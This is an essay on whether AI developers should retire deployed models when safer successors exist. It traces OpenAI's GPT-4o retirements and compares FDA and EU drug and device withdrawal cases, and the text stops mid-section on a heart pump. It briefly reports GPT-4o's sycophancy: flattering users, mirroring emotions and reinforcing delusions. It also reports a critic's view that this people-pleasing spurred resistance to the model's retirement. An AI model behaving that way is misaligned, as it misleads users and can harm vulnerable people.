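# Whether AI developers should withdraw deployed models once safer successors exist

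## How AI models are replaced, and the case of GPT-4o

Companies that develop large AI models now release new ones every few months. The older model often stays available, because some people prefer it and some businesses have built software around it. It is then called a legacy model, and the newer one offered in its place is its successor. The developer eventually switches the legacy model off, perhaps because few people still use it, because it uses computers that the successor needs, or because it behaves less safely than the successor. The safety reason is the hardest to weigh. If the successor is less likely to feed a user's delusion or help with a dangerous request, keeping the legacy model available exposes people to a risk that the developer already knows how to reduce, but switching it off takes something away from people who have come to rely on it.

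GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a well-documented case. OpenAI removed the model from its chatbot ChatGPT and brought it back after users protested. Six months later it removed the model again, but kept selling it to other companies for most of another year.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users never hold a copy. When a user types a question, their device sends the text to a data centre, where the model computes an answer and returns it.

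People use OpenAI's models either in the ChatGPT app or through other companies' software. The app gives them a default model or, on some plans, lets them pick one from a menu. Other companies use the API, an interface through which their software sends text to a model and receives its replies, so someone chatting with a shop's customer-service bot may be using an OpenAI model without knowing it.

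API customers who need predictable behaviour can request a snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed for as long as OpenAI offers it. GPT-4o had snapshots from May, August and November 2024. Other API names can point to different models over time. For example, `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends it in its *Changelog* for trying out improvements rather than for running a product.

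"GPT-4o" was the name of a series of models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six changes to the version in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025. When OpenAI announced the first, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but admitted that it did not yet have a good way to describe how the responses differed. A safety claim such as "GPT-4o flatters its users more than GPT-5 does" therefore can't be tested unless it includes a date.

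Because every reply comes from machines the developer controls, the developer can end everyone's access at once by no longer answering requests. A drug company cannot do this with tablets it has already sold, and an AI developer cannot do it once it has published a model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running them whatever OpenAI later decides.

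A developer that hosts its model has no practical excuse for leaving a dangerous version in use. But users have no copy of their own, so those who depend on the model lose it as soon as the developer ends their access. The developer can also withdraw a model in stages, cutting off some customers before others or retiring one snapshot before the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Deprecation, retirement and withdrawal

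In its API documentation OpenAI sorts models into three states. An active model works and has no announced end. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. After shutdown, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Deprecation is therefore only the announcement; retirement is the end of access itself. Even that end has exceptions, since some customers can arrange with OpenAI's sales team to keep a model running for them past the date. (The company's use of "legacy" is narrower than the ordinary one. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as the page stood in August 2026, it means a model that no longer receives updates.)

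Withdrawal means retiring a model because its developer, or someone with authority over the developer, no longer judges its risks acceptable. On the day it happens, a withdrawal can look like any other retirement, since the model disappears from the menu either way. The difference shows in how the developer carries it out. A company retiring a model because few people use it can give months of notice and let business customers keep access longer, but either would be hard to defend if the company believed the model was hurting people. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for most API models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

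OpenAI opens the same documentation by linking safer models to the retirement of older ones: "As we launch safer and more capable models, we regularly retire older models." OpenAI presents safety here as a selling point of the new models and does not claim to have found any particular old model too dangerous to keep.

### GPT-4o from launch to shutdown

GPT-4o drew attention at its launch partly because people could use it without paying. Until then, free users had GPT-3.5, while the stronger GPT-4 was for subscribers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*.

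A year later, an update established GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users whatever the merits of what they have written. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT, describing the change as a subtle one that made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. On 29 April it announced that it had reversed the update because the responses were overly agreeable. That June, OpenAI also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. That update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

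These two rollbacks are the closest thing to safety withdrawals in OpenAI's release notes of the period. In each case, the company named a fault and removed the faulty version within days, without keeping it available for people who liked it. These were easy cases, because hardly anyone can have built a business or a habit on a version less than a week old. Both times, OpenAI improved things by restoring an older version, so newer versions should not be assumed to be safer.

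The April reversal undid one update but did not change GPT-4o's general character. Ten months later, the technology site The Decoder still described the model as known for a people-pleasing style (*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users, and removed GPT-4o. Users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Restoring it only to subscribers is easier to understand as a commercial compromise than as a safety measure, since paying for a service doesn't show that a person copes well with flattery.

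OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, the tailored assistants they set up within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users could still open old conversations, which continued on newer models.

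GPT-4o remained available in the API after these changes. OpenAI has been withdrawing it there one version at a time, and as of early December 2026 some versions are still available.

| What ended | OpenAI's notice | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Snapshot of May 2024 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
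| Snapshots of August and November 2024 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The API dates come from OpenAI's deprecations page. By November the page no longer listed the May 2024 snapshot among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with OpenAI having kept to its schedule. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last two snapshots, half its stated minimum. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for people who run websites, points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice. The policy would have allowed it for a safety concern, but nothing in the notice suggests one.

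### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the January 2026 announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The first was that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a typical day. The second was that the newer models now had what GPT-4o's admirers had missed: more personality, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

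ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* converts the 0.1% figure into roughly 800,000 people by applying it to the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's percentage describes a single day, however. The estimate could be too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week, or too low, because people who opened GPT-4o every few days would not all appear in one day's count. The denominator is a bigger problem, because only paying subscribers could open the menu of models, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. If OpenAI divided by everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of the people in the calculation could not choose GPT-4o, and the low share partly reflects OpenAI's own decision the previous August. The share is little evidence of how much the model mattered to those who could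 still choose it.

OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did not say that GPT-4o was dangerous or that GPT-5.2 was safer. Much of the announcement leans towards fewer restrictions. OpenAI promised to cut back "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers, and to keep working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. It also did not cite safety when it announced the end of GPT-4o's May 2024 snapshot in the API, along with other old models. Its stated aims were to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

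Others did make the safety case. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports that one critic, Terre, thought the way OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human feedback left it prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions, all of which can feel like care in the short term. Terre even counted the campaign to save the model as evidence against it, arguing that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement. But people also campaign to keep things that are good for them, and by this reasoning user support could never count in a model's favour.

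Safety may have played a part that OpenAI preferred not to mention. The company was defending lawsuits over the model by then, which gave it a good reason to avoid calling the model unsafe in public. The timing of one API shutdown also fits. OpenAI shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API name that tracked the chat-tuned version in ChatGPT, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The GPT-4o snapshots it kept selling were from 2024, before the update that it had to reverse.

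But the rest of what OpenAI did looks like a routine product retirement. It gave two weeks' notice in the app, made an exception for business customers, and kept selling the remaining snapshots for up to eleven months to developers, who could build companion chatbots on them. These choices would need explaining if OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4o as a whole was too risky to offer. The simplest reading is that it retired GPT-4o for the reasons it stated, and that any gain in safety was a by-product.

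### The same pattern with GPT-5.6

Retirements have since become more frequent. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, apart from a brief absence in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had removed it from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026. It removed GPT-5.5 on 14 October.

In late November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would also retire GPT-5.6. The model was released on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The Spanish news site Qué!, in *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), gives 23 December as its last day in ChatGPT, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default. People grew fond of the model even in those five and a half months. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans were calling the replacement inferior.

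Business customers face the same pace of replacement. In August OpenAI told companies still using the original GPT-5 through the API to move to GPT-5.6 Sol before a shutdown on 11 December. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

Developers already switch off old models routinely, and they can do it for reasons that have little to do with safety. The GPT-4o record leaves open whether a safer successor, by itself, creates a duty to withdraw the older model. The question applies when the successor really is safer and nothing new has come to light about the older model, which its developer judged fit to release and which people have used ever since. In that case, the older model is exactly as risky as it was before the successor existed.

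## How drug regulators decide when a safer drug appears

Drug regulators also have to decide whether an unchanged product can become unacceptable because a better one is available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its reasoning in detail in 1997, when it moved to withdraw terfenadine, a hay-fever drug sold as Seldane. The FDA had known for years that terfenadine could cause fatal heart rhythms, but had judged the risk tolerable. It changed its mind after approving a safer drug that gave the same relief.

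### The legal test

Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, lists the grounds on which the FDA must withdraw a drug's approval. One is that experience or testing shows the drug "is unsafe" for its approved uses. Another is that the drug "is not shown to be safe" when new evidence is weighed together with the old.

The "not shown to be safe" ground is easier to meet because the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. It only has to find that the evidence no longer shows the drug to be safe. This finding requires new evidence, either clinical experience that the agency lacked when it approved the drug or tests by newer methods. The company can ask for a hearing before it loses the approval. In an emergency, the US health secretary can suspend an approval immediately and offer the hearing afterwards, but must make that decision personally.

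Neither ground mentions alternatives, but they matter because of what the FDA means by "safe". Almost any effective drug harms some of the people who take it, so the FDA treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. A drug can therefore fail the test without becoming more dangerous. If patients can get the same relief from a pill that doesn't endanger them, the riskier pill has no added benefit to justify its risk.

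The FDA can also skip most of the formal process, according to *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. The agency may tell a company that a problem is serious enough to take its drug off the market, and ask it to give up its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the FDA publishes a brief summary of both sides' reasons.

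Article 116 of the European Union's Directive 2001/83/EC, in the version in force at the end of 2020, requires national authorities to suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's authorisation if they conclude that the medicine is harmful, that it doesn't work, that its contents are not as declared, or that its "risk-benefit balance is not favourable". Like the American statute, the article doesn't specify what the medicine should be compared with.

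### How terfenadine endangered the heart

The FDA approved terfenadine in 1985. It was the first antihistamine on the US market that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in clinical trials, which the agency considered an important safety advantage for many users. Reports of serious heart problems followed. The FDA's notice proposing the drug's withdrawal, *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997), explains how these problems arose.

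Very little terfenadine normally reaches the bloodstream, because the enzyme CYP3A4 first converts almost all of it into fexofenadine, the molecule that relieves sneezing and itching. But some common medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin and the antifungal ketoconazole, block the enzyme, and liver disease can impair it. Unconverted terfenadine then builds up in the blood.

At high levels, terfenadine interferes with the potassium channels that heart cells use to reset themselves electrically after each beat. This can happen even in a person taking the recommended dose. The slower reset shows on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval, and it raises the risk of a fast, abnormal rhythm called torsades de pointes. A short episode causes dizziness or fainting, but a longer one can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless reversed promptly.

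The danger therefore lay mainly in particular combinations, and the FDA first tried to prevent them. In 1992 it had the label carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind it can require. The manufacturer, Hoechst Marion Roussel, wrote to health professionals in 1990, 1992 and 1996. Dangerous prescribing fell significantly but didn't stop. Three studies published in 1996 found that patients were still getting terfenadine with drugs that block the enzyme, and one showed that pharmacies' computerised checks let some of these prescriptions through.

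The FDA also argued that even perfect doctors and pharmacists could not have prevented every dangerous use of the drug. Hay fever comes and goes, so people keep leftover pills. Months after hearing the warning, someone might take one while on an antibiotic prescribed by a different doctor.

### The Director's five findings

The FDA had encouraged Hoechst Marion Roussel to develop fexofenadine as a drug in its own right, and it approved the result, Allegra, on 25 July 1996. The notice proposing to withdraw terfenadine appeared on 14 January 1997. In it Janet Woodcock, Director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, made five findings:

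1. Until the FDA approved fexofenadine, terfenadine was a unique treatment option and its risks were acceptable.
2. Terfenadine gives no group of patients any benefit that fexofenadine doesn't, because fexofenadine is identical to the molecule that does terfenadine's work.
3. Fexofenadine lacks the serious heart risks, and about five months of US sales had produced no reports of serious arrhythmias.
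4. Despite letters, label changes and education campaigns, people were still taking terfenadine with a growing list of drugs that block the enzyme, and nobody could expect this to end completely.
5. Terfenadine was therefore no longer shown to be safe under the conditions on which its approval rested.

The first finding matters because two other antihistamines that didn't cause drowsiness were already on sale in the US, astemizole since 1988 and loratadine (Claritin) since 1993. The FDA had kept terfenadine on the market alongside both because people respond differently to drugs, often for unknown reasons. Some patients may have got more relief from terfenadine than from either competitor, and others may have been allergic to the competitors or unable to tolerate them. The agency thought terfenadine's risks, much reduced by the warnings, were worth accepting as long as the drug was "a unique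 molecule".

The FDA cited no study of patients who needed terfenadine in particular. The possibility that such patients existed was enough for it to keep a hay fever drug with a potentially fatal side effect on the market. The argument for doing so is that regulators can't easily identify these patients in advance, and would learn who they were only after withdrawing the drug. The argument against it is that the patients exposed to the heart risk mattered just as much, and that hay fever is rarely serious enough to justify a risk of death.

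With fexofenadine, the FDA did not have to choose between those arguments. The body converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, and it was the fexofenadine that had helped patients who took terfenadine. The FDA could therefore conclude that no group would lose its treatment without having to test each one.

Five months of fexofenadine sales could easily have missed a rare arrhythmia, but the pharmacology already supported the drug's safety, and the sales record served as a further check. People had been taking terfenadine for more than eleven years, and most of what reached their blood was fexofenadine, so the FDA expected no new side effects. Fexofenadine had also not lengthened the QT interval at doses well above the recommended one.

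The FDA was less consistent about how fully fexofenadine replaced terfenadine. Its notice said that fexofenadine provided "essentially all" of terfenadine's benefits, while its plain-language statement for the public said "nearly all". A year later it told consumers that the benefits were exactly the same. If "nearly all" was right, some patients stood to lose some benefit, but the FDA never identified which patients or which benefits.

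The FDA did identify one inconvenience, which was that no fexofenadine pill yet existed to replace Seldane-D, a combination of terfenadine and the decongestant pseudoephedrine. Woodcock proposed to withdraw Seldane-D anyway, because patients could take fexofenadine and buy pseudoephedrine over the counter. The FDA called this a "minor inconvenience" that the gain in heart safety more than offset. It was willing to make every Seldane-D user take a second pill, although it had been unwilling to deprive a hypothetical few patients of relief.

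### A slow exit

The withdrawal came almost two years after the notice. Hoechst Marion Roussel and Baker Norton, which made the generic version, asked for a hearing in February 1997, and terfenadine stayed on sale in the meantime. The FDA advised patients to talk to their doctors about switching.

In December 1997 the FDA approved Allegra-D, which combined fexofenadine with a decongestant. Hoechst Marion Roussel then announced that it would stop distributing Seldane and Seldane-D on 1 February 1998, and Baker Norton stopped distributing its generic (FDA, 1998). Pharmacies could sell their remaining stock. The FDA had been ready to make patients take two separate pills, but Hoechst kept Seldane-D on sale until Allegra-D was ready.

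The companies dropped their hearing requests that summer. The FDA's final order, *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1998), took effect on 4 November 1998, more than two years after the agency approved Allegra. The FDA also announced it would not accept applications for new generic copies.

Hoechst Marion Roussel had less to lose from terfenadine's withdrawal than its hearing request implied. Its patent on the drug was expiring as it launched fexofenadine, according to the trade newsletter article *Fexofenadine*, and the FDA moved to withdraw terfenadine only weeks after approving the first generic. The company officially contested the withdrawal while heavily promoting the replacement. This doesn't weaken the medical case for withdrawal, but it does mean that patients were steered away from a drug that was about to get cheaper. The FDA did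 not discuss price in its notice.

Because the companies gave up their hearing, nobody tested the FDA's legal argument. The statute requires new evidence about the drug under review, but much of the new evidence in 1997 concerned a different drug. BioCentury's *Implications of FDA's Seldane decision* (1997), published the week after the decision, noted that it raised questions about what the agency would do when other safer versions of approved drugs appeared.

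### Why Europe kept the same drug

European regulators reviewed terfenadine in the same year and left most of it on the market. France had already revoked the drug's approval, according to The Pharma Letter's *HMR Launches Telfast 120 In The UK* (1997). In February 1997 France asked the EU's expert committee on medicines whether terfenadine's risks outweighed its benefits, taking into account the other non-drowsy antihistamines on sale.

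That November the committee voted 21 to 3 to keep the standard 60 mg tablet, with tighter instructions, according to the *Final Opinion of the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1998) from EMEA, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was then called. It recommended withdrawing the 120 mg tablet because one tablet was already the maximum daily dose and the committee thought some people would occasionally take two (EMEA, *Opinion of the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products*, 1998). Tablets combining terfenadine with pseudoephedrine were also to be withdrawn (EMA, *Terfenadine*).

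The committee had seven studies of patient records, the largest covering about a million people. Together, the studies suggested that the heart risk was low for every non-drowsy antihistamine, though higher than for people who took none, and they gave no evidence that terfenadine was worse than the others. Doctors had reported more serious heart problems with terfenadine, but the committee thought a recent rise in those reports probably reflected extra attention to the drug. It also noted that some competing drugs seemed about as capable of harming the heart, and concluded that it had no basis for singling terfenadine out.

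The committee did not dispute that the combinations were dangerous. In one study, patients who took terfenadine with drugs that block the enzyme had a relative risk of about 24, with a plausible range of 7 to 76. Three members dissented, citing French experience, including deaths, and arguing that stricter instructions would not make people use the drug safely.

The two regulators reached different decisions largely because they compared terfenadine with different alternatives. The European committee compared it with a group of drugs, some of which had similar problems, while the FDA compared it with fexofenadine, which didn't. Fexofenadine was on sale in Britain by March 1997, but the committee did not name it in its scientific conclusions. The FDA's comparison seems more useful wherever fexofenadine was available, because a patient giving up terfenadine could switch to the best replacement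 rather than an average one.

### Troglitazone and its two replacements

The FDA's next case was troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, a pill for type 2 diabetes that could destroy the liver. The agency had known about the severe liver damage since 1997, the year it approved the drug. The manufacturer strengthened the label's warnings several times and recommended close monitoring of patients' livers. In March 1999, an FDA advisory committee recommended keeping troglitazone available for patients whose diabetes other drugs did not control well.

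A year later the FDA asked the company to withdraw it. By then two drugs in the same class, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos), had been on the market for up to nine months. The agency concluded from their record that they offered the same benefits with less danger to the liver. "We are now confident that patients have safer alternatives," Woodcock said in the announcement (FDA, 2000).

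Nearly 500,000 Americans were taking troglitazone at the time, and the FDA had linked it to 90 cases of liver failure, including 63 deaths, according to California Healthline's *REZULIN*. Even so, Woodcock told reporters that this was not an emergency and that people did not need to stop taking the drug immediately. The announcement told patients to discuss other treatments with their doctors before stopping, since untreated diabetes is also dangerous. CBS News' *FDA Opts For Safer Diabetes Drugs* reported that the manufacturer agreed to the withdrawal but insisted that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

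Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone were different molecules from troglitazone, so the FDA could not know that every patient who did well on troglitazone would do equally well on one of them. By the reasoning it had used for terfenadine before Allegra, it might have kept troglitazone as another option. The FDA didn't explain why it treated the two drugs differently, but the cases differed in two obvious ways. Troglitazone's liver damage was harder to avoid because, unlike terfenadine's risk, it didn't depend on a short list of other medicines that doctors could tell patients not to take. Troglitazone also had two replacements, so a patient who couldn't tolerate one could try the other.

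Critics thought the agency had waited too long. Representative Henry Waxman called for an investigation into why it had relied on monthly blood tests to protect patients. A second California Healthline report cited the objection that liver failure sometimes came on too suddenly for monthly tests to prevent it. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* recounts that troglitazone had been withdrawn from the British market because of deaths from liver damage, while the FDA responded at first with a label change. People were harmed while the agency waited for evidence about the replacements.

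The nine months of evidence were enough to check whether the new drugs shared troglitazone's known fault, but too short to reveal what other faults they might have. In 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone because of suspected heart risks. According to I.M. Matters' *Rosiglitazone restricted to patients who can't take other drugs* (2010), the agency admitted that the evidence was not definitive, but it had nothing reliable to refute the concern.

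This time the FDA kept rosiglitazone on the market for patients who might need it and restricted everyone else's access. Pioglitazone was still available, but some patients had reasons to avoid it, and the FDA had just begun investigating whether it was linked to bladder cancer. Withdrawing rosiglitazone would have left those patients without this kind of treatment, while a label change alone would not have ensured that only suitable patients took it.

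### Warfarin, which some patients still need

Doctors have prescribed warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for more than seventy years, and it remains in use alongside several safer successors. Patients need regular blood tests to keep the dose right, and the drug interacts with many foods and medicines. Newer drugs, known as direct oral anticoagulants, don't require routine tests. In people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, they prevent strokes at least about as well as warfarin and cause less bleeding inside the skull. *Warfarin After Seven Decades* (Leite, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recommends that most of these patients now take one of the newer drugs.

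People with mechanical heart valves are the clearest exception. In a trial called RE-ALIGN, researchers gave some of these patients warfarin and others the newer drug dabigatran. *The use of direct oral anticoagulants in children* reports that the researchers stopped the trial early, after enrolling 252 patients, because those on dabigatran had more clots and more major bleeding. A later trial tested apixaban, another newer drug, in people with one type of mechanical valve. It also ended early, because apixaban did not protect them well enough.

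Leite and colleagues describe two more groups for whom warfarin or a closely related drug works better: people with both atrial fibrillation and rheumatic heart disease, and people with a high-risk form of an immune disorder that causes clots. New evidence can shorten the list. In a recent trial of patients with clots in the heart's main pumping chamber after a heart attack, the newer drug rivaroxaban cleared the clots about as often as warfarin did, in roughly 96% of patients.

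A regulator that looked only at the average patient could make a respectable case for withdrawing warfarin, but withdrawal would harm people with mechanical heart valves, possibly fatally. The FDA's second finding about terfenadine would not hold for warfarin, which gives some groups a benefit that its successors don't. If warfarin stays on the market, doctors can prescribe the newer drugs to most people and keep warfarin for those who need it.

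A drug that is better for someone starting treatment may not be better for a frail older patient already settled on the old one. In the FRAIL-AF trial, researchers randomly assigned frail people aged 75 or over who were stable on warfarin or a similar drug either to stay on it or to switch. Serious bleeding was about 1.7 times as common among those who switched, with no reduction in clots, according to *Hypertension, Atrial Fibrillation, and Orthostatic Hypotension in Older Adults*. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity* gives the difference as about one extra patient with bleeding for every 17 who switched.

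The wider evidence is less alarming but doesn't favour switching either. *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Karakasis, Gómez-Huelgas and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of frail older patients, including FRAIL-AF, with 57,099 people in all, and found no clear difference in strokes, major bleeding or deaths between those who switched and those who stayed on their old drug. The studies' results differed, and the choice of new drug seemed to matter. In one study, patients who switched to apixaban did better than those who stayed on warfarin, while patients who switched to rivaroxaban did worse. These results don't prove that switching is harmless, but they do show why evidence from new patients can't settle what to do with existing ones.

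### Written criteria for replacing inhalers

Older asthma inhalers propelled the medicine with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. US law bans nonessential products that release such chemicals, but for years the FDA classed the inhalers as essential. The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential-Use Determinations* (2002) set out in advance the terms for ending that status.

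The motive was environmental. The old inhalers were no more dangerous to the people using them than the new ones, so patients were being asked to change for everyone else's benefit. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics*, a CFC inhaler can lose its essential status when all of the following are true:

- At least one CFC-free product with the same active ingredient is on the market, for the same use and by the same route into the body, and is about as convenient.
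- Manufacturers can make enough of the alternative to meet patients' needs, or will be able to.
- Adequate data exist from the alternative's use by US patients after approval.
- The alternative, together with other available products, adequately serves the patients who medically required the old inhaler.

If the old medicine was sold under two or more separate approvals, at least two CFC-free products had to be available. The FDA can also remove an essential use on other grounds, for instance when nobody sells the product any more. By July 2026 only one use remained on the list, for a type of anaesthetic spray.

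Manufacturers had plenty of time to switch to CFC-free inhalers. The first one containing albuterol, the most familiar of these medicines, reached the US market in 1996, and two more followed in 2001 and 2004, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*. The FDA announced the ban in 2005, and it took effect at the end of 2008, twelve years after the first alternative.

Patients paid more for albuterol after the ban on CFC inhalers. The CFC inhalers had included cheap generics, while the replacements were all branded. Anupam Jena and colleagues studied more than 140,000 asthma patients who had private insurance. In 2004 these patients paid an average of $13.60 themselves each time they filled an albuterol prescription. By 2008 they were paying $25.00, and by 2010 the figure had come down to $21.00, according to MDedge's *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban*. The editors of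 the journal that published the study accused manufacturers of using the ban to raise the price of an inhaler from about $13 to more than $50, according to OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015).

The effect on health seems to have been small, at least for people with insurance. In Jena's study, each $10 increase in cost was associated with a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in adults' use of the inhalers and 0.5 points in children's. Hospital admissions and emergency visits for asthma did not rise. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016) compared children whose health plans raised their charges after the ban with children whose plans didn't. Families in the first group paid about $6 more a month, but the children used their inhalers just as much.

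Neither result covers people without insurance, who faced the full price. Jena's co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic pointed out this gap in Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. The article also cites estimates that inhalers produced less than a thousandth of all CFC emissions, and notes that the new propellant is itself a powerful greenhouse gas. The FDA's criteria ensured that a working replacement was available but didn't mention its price, unless "adequately served" includes affordability.

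### What the decisions turned on

| Older product | Alternative | Alternative's time in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine, US | The molecule that gave terfenadine its benefit | About 5 months | Approval withdrawn |
| Terfenadine 60 mg, EU | Other non-drowsy antihistamines as a group | Several years for some | Kept with stricter instructions |
| Troglitazone, US | Two drugs of the same class | Up to 9 months | Removed at the FDA's request |
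| Rosiglitazone, US | One drug of the same class, unsuitable for some patients | About 11 years | Restricted |
| Warfarin | Several newer drugs, which fail some groups | More than a decade | Still in use |
| CFC albuterol inhalers, US | Same medicine, different propellant | 12 years for the first | Phased out |

In the terfenadine and troglitazone cases, the FDA had known about the harm for years before it acted. Safer alternatives changed its view of what patients would lose if the older drug were withdrawn. A product can therefore become unacceptable even when its own risks stay the same, because people no longer have to accept those risks to get the benefit.

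The argument for withdrawing an older drug works only if the alternative serves every group of patients that relied on it. Fexofenadine met that condition because it is the active metabolite of terfenadine, the drug it replaced. Few other products have that relationship to their predecessors, and AI models do not. The FDA had two replacements for troglitazone and accepted more uncertainty about whether they would serve every patient. When it could identify a group that the alternative would fail, as with rosiglitazone, it restricted the older drug but kept it available to that group.

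Regulators often act on weaker evidence when a drug simply turns out to be harmful. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found that the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports in 72% of withdrawals for adverse reactions. A few well-documented deaths can show that a drug is dangerous, but not that another drug will work in its place, so a withdrawal that depends on a successor also needs good evidence about the successor.

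The FDA was less demanding about the other drawbacks of switching. It accepted that Seldane-D users would have to take a second pill, and it required only "approximately the same level of convenience" from replacement inhalers. It had also tried warnings or closer monitoring before it sought to remove terfenadine and troglitazone from the market. Those measures could not help with CFC inhalers, which release the same gas however carefully patients use them.

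## How device regulators treat products already in use

Patients usually replace a withdrawn drug with another one, but some medical devices are implanted, and removing one can be more dangerous than leaving it in. The FDA therefore often has to decide both whether anyone else should get a faulty device and what to do about the people who already have it.

### Corrections, removals and bans

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law and that the agency would otherwise take legal action over. Removal means taking the device away from where it is used, while correction means addressing the problem there, for example by repairing the device, changing its label or having doctors monitor patients. A recalled artificial hip can therefore stay in the patient. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical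 Device Recall?*, companies often ask doctors to discuss with patients whether removing an implant would be riskier than keeping it.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause harm.

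A recall's class depends only on how dangerous the device is, so a Class I recall can leave every implanted device in place. The FDA chooses the class mainly by considering what injuries have occurred, how likely and serious further harm is, and who is most at risk. Alternatives matter more when the company plans the recall, because it should consider whether essential products will remain available.

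Companies start almost all recalls themselves. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device and to tell doctors to stop using it, but it has rarely needed to force a recall.

A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report it to the FDA within ten working days. It doesn't have to report a change that only improves the device's performance or quality. Releasing a better version therefore doesn't by itself trigger a recall of the old one.

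The FDA can also ban a type of device, but only if it finds that the device deceives people or poses an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", and that changing the label would not correct the problem.

### The HVAD heart pump

Medtronic's HVAD is a pump that surgeons attach to the heart of someone with severe heart failure. Some patients have one while they wait for a transplant, and others keep it for life. The FDA first approved it in 2012.

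The ENDURANCE trial compared the HVAD with a rival pump, the HeartMate II, in 446 patients who were not due for a transplant. Survival was about the same, but 29.7% of the HVAD patients had strokes, against 12.1% of the others, according to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*. Later comparisons using patient records from ordinary care also linked the HVAD to more deaths. In addition, the pump sometimes restarted late, or not at all, after stopping. Medtronic had received over 100 complaints about this, involving 14 deaths and 13 pump removals, according to the FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021).

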